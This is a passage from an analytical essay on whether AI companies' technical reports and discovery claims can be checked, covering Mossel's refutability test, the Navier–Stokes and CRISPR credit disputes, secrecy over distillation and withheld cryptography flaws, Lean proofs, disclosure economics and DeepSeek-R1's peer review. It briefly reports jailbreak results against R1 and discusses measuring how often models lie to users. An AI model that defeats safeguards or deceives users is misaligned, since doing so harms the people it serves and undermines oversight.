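The third problem, information restriction, is that a closed model generally returns only text. For each next word, a language model calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and researchers can learn a lot from those probabilities. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice. A researcher can compare the two probabilities directly in an open-weight model but has to ask a closed one which word is more sensible, which also tests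 how well the model answers questions. A doctor who wanted to know how confident a closed model was in a diagnosis would have the same difficulty, because the confidence a model states may not match its probabilities.

From these three problems Michaelov and colleagues derive a table of what each kind of model is good for.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
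|---|---|---|
| Showing that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Producing candidate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring what a model does | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, after dealing with all three problems | Yes |
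| Explaining a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need the training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues are too generous in the right-hand column when they give open-weight models an unqualified "yes" for comparisons. Contamination can inflate an open-weight model's score too if the developer hides the training data, and they themselves call this a potentially substantial confound. Rogers's definition is safer here, though it leaves researchers with far fewer models to use.

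They conclude that researchers shouldn't choose a closed model over an open-weight one merely because of its reported performance. This is sensible advice when the reported gap is a few points, but it is harder to follow when the closed model can do something that no open one can. The most dramatic claims of 2026 have been about such abilities.

### Mossel on claims of machine reasoning

In *The Refutability Gap* (January 2026), the mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues that it is unscientific to claim that a language model discovered something by reasoning. Such claims, he says, fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test, by which a statement is scientific only if evidence could show it to be false. Mossel objects to the claim about the model's reasoning, not to the discovery itself, such as a theorem, which may well be true.

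One reason for this view is that an idea credited to the model might have been in its training data, perhaps in another language or in different terms, and outsiders can't search that data. The company may also have updated the model since, in which case even the original team can't repeat the experiment. Reports of discoveries seldom include the full conversation with the model, so readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the scientists. Companies also publish successes more readily than failures. Without the failures, or any estimate of what the same people would have achieved without AI, nobody can judge how much the model helped.

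Mossel therefore asks for publication of the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the finished model, and the complete transcript. If the claim is that AI made a group of scientists more productive, they should also report who worked on the project, how hard they worked, and what resources they used.

The claim that a model found a result by itself passes Popper's test of refutability, since anyone who finds the same result in an older paper has refuted it. This happened in October 2025, after an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. But outsiders can't confirm such a claim by searching and finding nothing, because the source may be something they can't search. The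 evidence can therefore count heavily against the company but only weakly in its favour, which is a serious defect that Popper's test doesn't cover.

In June 2026 Mossel issued a new version under the title *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*. It keeps the four pitfalls and the list of what companies should publish, but frames the question as reasoning versus plagiarism. The January version raised this only near the end, as a matter of fair use of other people's work. The new framing is better because plagiarism is the rival explanation that an investigator would have to rule out. Mossel also now cites IBM's Granite models, which earned IBM its record score for transparency, as an exception to the general secrecy.

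### Two disputes about credit

Three months later mathematicians were arguing about this. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Software has checked every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust OpenAI about the mathematics.

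People disagree about where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been applying an outside force to the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations that leaves out viscosity. They had their main result by 15 August, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, and Buckmaster had been putting drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, launched its agents, and had a proof about 88 hours later. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the Codex sessions and says he got no answer.

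OpenAI denies that its researchers or its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, but says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports a firmer denial from OpenAI, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI might have used older sessions but not recent ones. Outsiders can't check either statement. Buckmaster has not accused OpenAI of copying, but he has called for an independent investigation.

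Mathematicians can learn from the proofs themselves. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found published papers without Buckmaster's help.

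Buckmaster became suspicious after hearing that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because almost nobody else was working that way. But the official statement of the problem has four versions, two of which allow a force, and OpenAI says it assigned all four to different groups of agents. For the Euler result, OpenAI's agents did not use the force that Buckmaster and Alpöge had used, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told reporters that the model had reached its result by totally different means, according to Scientific American.

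All of this fits OpenAI's account, but it doesn't rule out that some of Buckmaster's sessions were in the training data, because a model can pick up a useful hint and still produce quite a different proof.

The work OpenAI describes was far from an experiment that others could repeat. OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training, and switched its agents to a newer version partway through. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups of agents, so people made some of the important choices. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts. It was also more open about failure than Mossel might have expected, disclosing that it had tried all the open prize problems and that Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens its agents wrote.

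Anthropic had a similar dispute over a discovery in biology. In September 2026 it said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search.

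Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't address Mestre's own explanation. A full transcript of the search would address it, and Anthropic could publish one without revealing anything about its training data. Other laboratories can study the enzymes, whose function was still unknown in early October, without settling who or what found them.

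### Where the view allows exceptions

People who hold this view accept some evidence from closed models. A single success shows that something is possible, and Rogers, like Michaelov and colleagues, allows a closed model's performance to serve as an upper bound for others to aim at. This exception covers less of a technical report than it seems to. An outsider who watches a closed model translate a difficult poem knows it can be done, but someone who reads in a report that the model scored 90% on a translation test has to trust the company about the test setup and about whether the questions were in the model's training data. If the company hasn't released the model, outsiders can't test it themselves.

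Solutions that people can check are a stronger exception, because a correct solution is correct even if it was copied. A correct proof from OpenAI's system also shows that the system can produce such a proof, but not that it could do so without hints or how it would do on the next problem. The proof's correctness is also no reason to believe the other numbers a company publishes.

Hundreds of millions of people use closed models, so a researcher who wants to know whether chatbots change people's opinions, or give worse answers to some groups, should study the products people use. Rogers calls independent analysis of commercial systems strictly necessary, and suggests studying whether users trust oversimplified answers and whether students learn more. Researchers likewise tested Google Translate for gender bias without knowing how it worked.

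This last exception shows that a result can be evidence even if nobody can repeat it, which is a problem for the view as people usually state it. A study of how people used ChatGPT in 2023 can't be repeated, but neither can a study of that year's flu season, and the flu study is still science. Studies like the ChatGPT one differ from most technical reports because people independent of the company chose the questions and collected the data. If the real objection is that technical reports lack this independence, a company could meet part of it by letting outsiders run the tests, even while keeping the model's design and training data secret.

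The exceptions are least useful for the claims that matter most for safety, such as how often a model lies. One transcript of a model lying to a user shows that it can lie, and readers can give that admission considerable weight because companies have little reason to invent it. But a claim that the model lies in fewer than one conversation in a thousand is a measurement that depends on which version the company tested, what instructions and filters were in place, which conversations the company chose, and how it decided what counted as a lie.

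## The view that withholding is justified and the reports still inform

The companies argue that they have good reasons to keep some things secret, and that readers can still learn a lot from what they publish. They don't claim that outsiders could repeat their work from a system card. Their two arguments need separate support. For example, a hospital has excellent reasons to keep its patients' records private, but those reasons don't help readers of its studies check the numbers.

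### Competition

The GPT-4 report gave two reasons for secrecy, competition and safety. When it came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as big a reason as competition but would become one. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same.

The public knows Google's reasons mainly from press reports. In 2023 The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, had told staff to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. Two years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

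Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Unlike a commercial reason, this would justify hiding a better training method even from academics with nothing to sell. But it fits awkwardly with Anthropic's business. The company sells some of the strongest models in the world and announces what they can do, which shows rivals what is possible and worth spending money on.

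Competition is a good reason to hide a model's architecture, its mixture of training data and how the company used its compute. Meta relied on GPT-3's published design to copy it, and a rival who knew which data mixture worked for GPT-6 could skip many of the failed experiments that led to it. Competition is a much weaker reason to hide how a finished model behaves, but the companies also use it to justify that. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

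Secrecy about training data also makes a company harder to sue, an advantage that companies don't mention when they give their reasons for withholding. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

### Copying through distillation

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without knowing how it was made, by training another model on its outputs. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this method, known as distillation, legitimate and widely used, since companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objected to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilling Claude. By Anthropic's count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collected more than 16 million exchanges.

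Anthropic presents distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It writes in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation lets developers "copy frontier AI capabilities without creating proportionally robust safeguards". This is plausible, because a model trained on Claude's answers to programming questions can learn to program without acquiring the filters and monitoring that Anthropic has built around Claude.

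OpenAI worries most about its models' reasoning. Current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI keeps the exact text from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an effort to extract that text, which can "help others reproduce the model's capabilities". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, offers experimental evidence for this. According to O'Shei's summary in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries of it.

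Distillation gives OpenAI a real reason to hide its models' exact reasoning, but not to leave the architecture or training data out of a technical report. A rival can train on a model's outputs without knowing how many layers it has. If anything, distillation makes keeping those details secret less valuable, since the rival can get some of the benefit without them.

Hiding the reasoning hinders science, because Mossel's test for a machine discovery requires the complete transcript. It also hurts customers. O'Shei complains that they pay for this text and need it, since it is often the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong.

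### Findings that would be dangerous to publish

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave a much more specific reason for secrecy. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected cryptographic methods. They have restricted access to the findings and are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

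If the companies published everything, people who learned the method could work on attacks against systems still in use, and replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Readers can act on the warning without the details. The companies advise everyone to move to the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is better evidence that they take the warning seriously than anything in the statement, and outsiders will be able to check part of it, because anyone who connects to a server can see what encryption it offers.

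Readers still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two government notices of 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in the other, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the attacks are not yet practical, but outsiders can't confirm that.

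The secrecy about dates is harder to defend. An exact timeline might help an adversary guess how difficult the discovery was, but it would also show how long the companies waited before telling the government. They say only that they did so "promptly". Security researchers who keep a flaw secret usually set a date for publishing it, and Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days for a repair. The joint statement sets no date. The companies could publish a digital fingerprint of their unpublished papers now, so that readers could later confirm what the companies had known and when.

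Anthropic published harmless findings in July, which makes it more credible when it says that the finding it withheld in December is dangerous. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other improves attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

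The companies' reasons are good ones for some omissions and hardly touch others:

| What a company leaves out | Competition | Distillation | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, data mixture, compute | Good reason | Little bearing | Weak reason, since few could afford to use them |
| Exact reasoning text | Good reason | Good reason | Good reason on subjects such as hacking |
| A way to attack encryption in use | Little bearing | No bearing | Good reason |
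| Prompts and scoring code for public benchmarks | Weak reason | Little bearing | Only for tests of dangerous skills |
| Share of test questions found in the training data | Weak reason | No bearing | No bearing |

A company could reveal what share of a benchmark's questions were in its training data, say 3%, without helping a rival or a criminal. Yet no company in the 2025 transparency index revealed this.

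### The 722 manuscripts

Readers can accept some results without trusting the company that publishes them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they came from the unreleased model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and that model's training began on 28 August. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%.

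About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a proof assistant. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and the software checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. Users can draw on a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Translating a proof into this form used to be very slow. Translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now do such translations in days.

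Lean checks the proof, but a person has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a careless version of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would then reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required a, b and c to be equal and positive, Lean would accept a one-line proof.

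The Lean statement can also be weaker than the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main result, but people who repeat that "45% are verified" imply that it does.

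After reading the statement, somebody else has to run the code, which can take a powerful machine. Buzzard could not check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through. None of this is a reason for general doubt, and the post gives no sign that OpenAI's code would fail these tests, but it points out that people had not yet done all of them in November.

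At its best, the method means readers have to take very little on trust. One 199-page manuscript proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the theorem's statement in Lean takes only nine lines and uses the shared library's own definition of the function. A mathematician can read those lines in a few minutes, and other people have already repeated the check.

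Papers without code depend on human readers to find errors. OpenAI withdrew three such papers the day after releasing 722 manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. These corrections count in favour of publishing full arguments, because a similar error in the private code behind a benchmark score could go unnoticed for years.

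A few results outside mathematics can be checked in the same way. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that Anthropic's attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and is harder to confirm. A Lean proof can help there, but experts must again check that it states the right theorem.

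A checked proof shows very little about the model. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a 45% success rate in an earlier company announcement. Both results could be accurate, because a success rate depends on how hard the problems are and who chose them. Checking proofs in Lean doesn't show which result better describes the model.

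Publishing the number of attempts was nevertheless an improvement. When OpenAI released ten proofs in August, at a cost of less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) observed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also estimates that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, and it summarized the reasoning instead of publishing the exact text. The three-hour average also doesn't indicate how much computing the zeta function result took, because that result didn't come from the standard procedure.

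Most claims in a system card come with nothing like a proof. Readers can't run a program to confirm that a model seldom deceives its users, so they have to consider what the company would have published if the results had been bad.

### What readers can infer from silence

Economists have studied this problem since Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In both papers' models, a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free. The seller may stay silent but can't lie.

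Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every company stayed silent, buyers would expect 50, so every company above 50 would do better to disclose. The silent companies would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would disclose too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers should therefore assume that a silent company has the lowest quality.

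Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost, such as the business a company loses when rivals use what it reveals. Call the cost c, and let t be the quality at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it gets t − c. If it stays silent, buyers treat it as an average silent company. Every company below t is silent, so that average is t/2. Therefore

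t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

The more disclosure costs, the less silence suggests a bad product. If disclosure costs 10, companies with a quality below 20 stay silent. Their average quality is 10, so buyers are right to think badly of them. If it costs 40, all companies below 80 stay silent, and their average is 40. A company with a quality of 79 would net only 39 by disclosing, so it stays silent even though its product is good. If disclosure costs 50 or more, no company discloses, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

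This supports the companies in withholding architecture and training data, where disclosure could seriously harm their business. OpenAI had little business to protect when it published GPT-3's design in 2020, and a missing parameter count would have looked stranger then than it does now. A parameter count also isn't favorable or unfavorable in itself, so readers couldn't infer much from its absence even if disclosure did the company no harm.

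But the model assumes that buyers know the cost of disclosure, and with AI they learn about it mostly from the companies. Suppose the true cost is 10 but the companies have convinced everyone that it is 40. Buyers then value a silent company at 40, so every company worth less than 50 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with less than 40. These silent companies are actually worth 25 on average. Companies therefore benefit from exaggerating the cost of disclosure, and readers should ask what a rival could actually do with each piece of omitted information.

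By that standard, silence about contamination is a bad sign. Disclosing the figure would do a company almost no competitive harm, and every company has the training data and public test questions needed to measure it. One remaining excuse is that the company may never have measured the overlap. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) analyses this kind of case, in which buyers can't be sure that a silent seller has the information. But searching the data costs little compared with training a model, and a company that expected a low figure would have reason to check. It is also a bad sign when a well-known benchmark appears in one system card and is missing from the next, since a company that has already run the test could publish the score at no extra expense.

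Real readers may be less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. One player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and another player had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, as the theory predicts, but the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when the number was hidden.

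## The view that models and reports should be opened and peer reviewed

Some researchers want companies to submit their reports to a journal or conference, as other scientists do, and to release their models so that outsiders can test them. They don't think readers should have to guess why a company left something out. A company can do one without the other. In 2023 Nature published Google's peer-reviewed paper on Med-PaLM, a model for answering medical questions, but Google kept the weights private. Many other companies release weights with a report that hasn't been peer reviewed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did both with its model R1, so R1 is the best test of this view so far.

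### The review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a preprint in January 2025, and Nature published the reviewed paper that September. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained a language model to solve problems in mathematics and programming by trial and error. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program gives an attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better attempts more likely, in proportion to

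A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where r is the attempt's own score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method therefore needs a starting model that already guesses right some of the time.

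The referees' comments led DeepSeek to tone down language that made the model sound human and to add details about its training data and safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's own news story. The referees also discussed with DeepSeek whether it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as people at OpenAI reportedly suspected. Nature published these exchanges in a referee file alongside the R1 paper. Authors had been able to choose this since 2020, and Nature (2025) made it automatic for papers submitted from 16 June, three months before the R1 paper came out.

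The paper's supplement runs to more than 70 pages and discloses the cost of training for the first time. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version that learned only by trial and error, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Making training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That excludes early experiments on smaller models and the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on V3, the model it started from. The widely reported $300,000 was therefore less than 5% of the combined cost of V3 and R1.

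To limit contamination, DeepSeek removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek admits that the filter misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated. Some later tests may be too, because V3's training data ran to July 2024. One is the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam that American students sat early that year, on which R1 scored 79.8%. The 2025 exam is a better check because it took place after R1's release, and R1 solved 75% of it. The small drop suggests that R1 had not simply memorized the 2024 answers, though the exam has only 15 questions.

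DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers from them. In an experiment described in the supplement, DeepSeek took a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and trained it by trial and error. The retrained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 exam, while Alibaba's own tuned version scored 7.9%. The method can therefore work without copied reasoning, but this doesn't show what was in R1's training data. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, another referee, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure either. He thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed OpenAI's examples.

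The safety results show that R1's share of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9% when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Many companies would have preferred to leave that figure out. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 30.4% on the same test. DeepSeek's filters cut R1's figure to 4.3%, but people who download the weights have to build their own. The main text warns about jailbreaks, but the referees let it describe R1's safety without filters as moderate and comparable with GPT-4o's. That description is fair for a test across 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o scored 75.2%, but not for the jailbreak test.

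### What stayed undisclosed, and who followed

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the code for running it and samples of its training data, but not the full data. For V3, it named only web pages and e-books as sources, mostly in Chinese and English, and didn't say how much data came from each. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post by an AI governance researcher, finds the R1 paper's disclosure of training data inadequate and calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws on the paper's supplement, but DeepSeek still scored below average in the 2025 index.

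Peer review also did not settle what R1's written reasoning means. Kambhampati praised DeepSeek's openness but told Science News that people still describe the model in overly human terms. The published paper still includes an "aha moment", in which R1-Zero interrupts itself to reconsider a step. Training rewarded every word of an attempt that ended in the right answer, including the dead ends, so Kambhampati sees no reason to think the words record how the model solved the problem.

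Scientific American reported that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. This is true only if we exclude BERT and GPT-3, whose papers passed conference review before language models became mass-market products. Nature used the occasion to invite other companies to do the same, in its editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025).

More than a year later, there is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has put a flagship GPT, Claude or Gemini model through a comparable review. Narrower closed systems have been peer reviewed, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems and was described in a Nature paper in November 2025. The companies could therefore submit a paper on a closed model, though a paper on a general-purpose model would have far more claims for referees to examine.

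### What fully open models make possible

Open weights alone allow a great deal of research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds. Five of these, such as compressing a model or combining it with another, were impossible without the weights, and two more were mostly impossible. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. But the open-weight models in the study generally came without training code or documented training data, so they were little help for studying how training had produced a particular behaviour.

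Fully open models can help researchers study how training data affects a model. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same public text in the same order, and EleutherAI saved 154 snapshots of each one during training. Researchers can find when an ability appears and look up the text the model had been trained on by then. EleutherAI also took late snapshots of some models, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training on the edited text. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping. Nobody could have run this controlled experiment on the training data with the finished weights alone.

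The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool called OLMoTrace that finds passages in its OLMo models' answers that also occur word for word in the training text. Mossel wanted a search tool like this to settle whether a model had produced something new or repeated its training text. OLMoTrace would miss a paraphrase or a translation, but anyone can download the training data and search for those in other ways.

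This approach is limited because fully open models are much smaller and less capable than the leading closed ones. What researchers learn from a model with 12 billion parameters may not hold for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Türkoğlu's study of 40 reports

Opening a model is not enough to make its report good science, judging by the reports on open-weight models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined what such reports present as new and whether they include tests of it. Türkoğlu started with the 171 language-model designs in Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of model code. The library's documentation linked to 64 eligible reports, from which Türkoğlu drew a random sample of 40, stratified by year, from 2020 to 2026.

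Twelve of the 40 reports made no claim of novelty about the model's architecture or training. The other 28 made 73 such claims. Only 19 of the claims came with a controlled comparison, between models matched in size, data and amount of training. For another 20, the models compared also differed in other ways, and for 34 there was no comparison. Eleven reports gave a controlled comparison for at least one of their claims, but only four did so for all of them.

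Plausible changes to a model often don't improve it. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 study in which Narang and colleagues tried many proposed modifications of the Transformer in a single code base and found that most brought no improvement. The presence of a new part in a successful model is therefore only weak evidence that the part contributed to its success.

The reports did no better on other basic standards. Four, all from before 2024, stated more than one training run or gave a spread across runs. Twenty-two copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, where the test setup might have been different, and eight retested all the rival models. Twenty-nine gave the number of training tokens and 12 gave the compute, but only the report on OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute and its partners, gave both along with the data mixture.

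Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read and classified the reports, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each quotation existed, but no human has checked the models' interpretations of the quotations. For claims that both of the first two models found, their agreement on the kind of comparison was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether a report fully described its data mixture was only 0.30. Grok decided 33 of the 73 claims, including 7 of the 19 that count as controlled. A human check could easily change these counts by a few claims, but it would have to find many errors to make controlled claims a majority.

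The sample also left out 80 designs whose documentation linked to no paper, and these are probably the worst documented. But the study judged only the text of each report, so it understates what fully open projects disclose. The first OLMo report, for example, got no credit for its data mixture even though the Allen Institute had released the entire dataset.

Open weights let outsiders test how well a finished model performs, but not the report's claims about which new parts helped. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4 and measure how well it writes software. To learn whether one of its new parts helped, they would have to train another model without that part, and having the weights doesn't reduce that work. Türkoğlu counted three novelty claims in the V4 report, which DeepSeek posted as a preprint in June 2026, and found no comparison for any of them. The V3 report also made three novelty claims,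 and it included controlled tests for two.

Openness did make the study possible, since Türkoğlu could compare the models' public code. Nobody outside OpenAI can make such a comparison for GPT-6.2. Türkoğlu found that 39 of the 48 designs added in 2025 took at least two of their three main components from another model, most often Meta's Llama, partly because the library's policy is to write new models as edits of old ones. Apart from an option that is off by default, the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones.

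### Seven rules for release reports

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules and measured the first five, which are in the table below. The other two are that authors should separate new parts from borrowed ones, and describe how their code differs from that of the most similar public model. Türkoğlu applied the rules to OLMoE and to Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from 2023. The last column shows the rules applied to the reviewed paper on R1.

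| Rule | OLMoE | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each new part, or admit that nobody did | Yes | No test, but its main features came from earlier work | In part |
| Report more than one training run, or admit to a single run | No | No | No |
| Retest rivals under one setup, and mark copied scores | Yes | Yes | Yes; OpenAI's o1 was the marked exception |
| Let outsiders evaluate the model, and report any results | Model released, but no results | Yes | Yes, with rankings from users' votes |
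| Give the data mixture, token count and compute | Yes | No | In part; no mixture for V3 |

R1 gets "in part" for the first rule because DeepSeek tested some parts of its method only on other models. For example, it rewarded R1, which has 671 billion parameters, for reasoning in a single language, but tested that reward on a model with 7 billion. DeepSeek also sampled up to 64 answers to each test question, which measures how much one finished model's answers vary, but not how different the model would be if DeepSeek trained it again.

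Peer review does not guarantee a good report, because reviewers often accept papers without a controlled comparison. The three reports that met the most rules in the study (OLMoE, ELECTRA and X-MOD) all appeared at reviewed conferences, though Türkoğlu did not check this. The papers on CodeGen and Mamba-2 also appeared at reviewed conferences, and they met none of the rules.

### Cost, speed and the limits of referees

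Türkoğlu doesn't expect companies to repeat a large training run, which would cost as much as the first one, and asks only for a sentence saying that they didn't. Adding that sentence requires no computing, but it makes the claim look weaker, which may be why authors leave it out.

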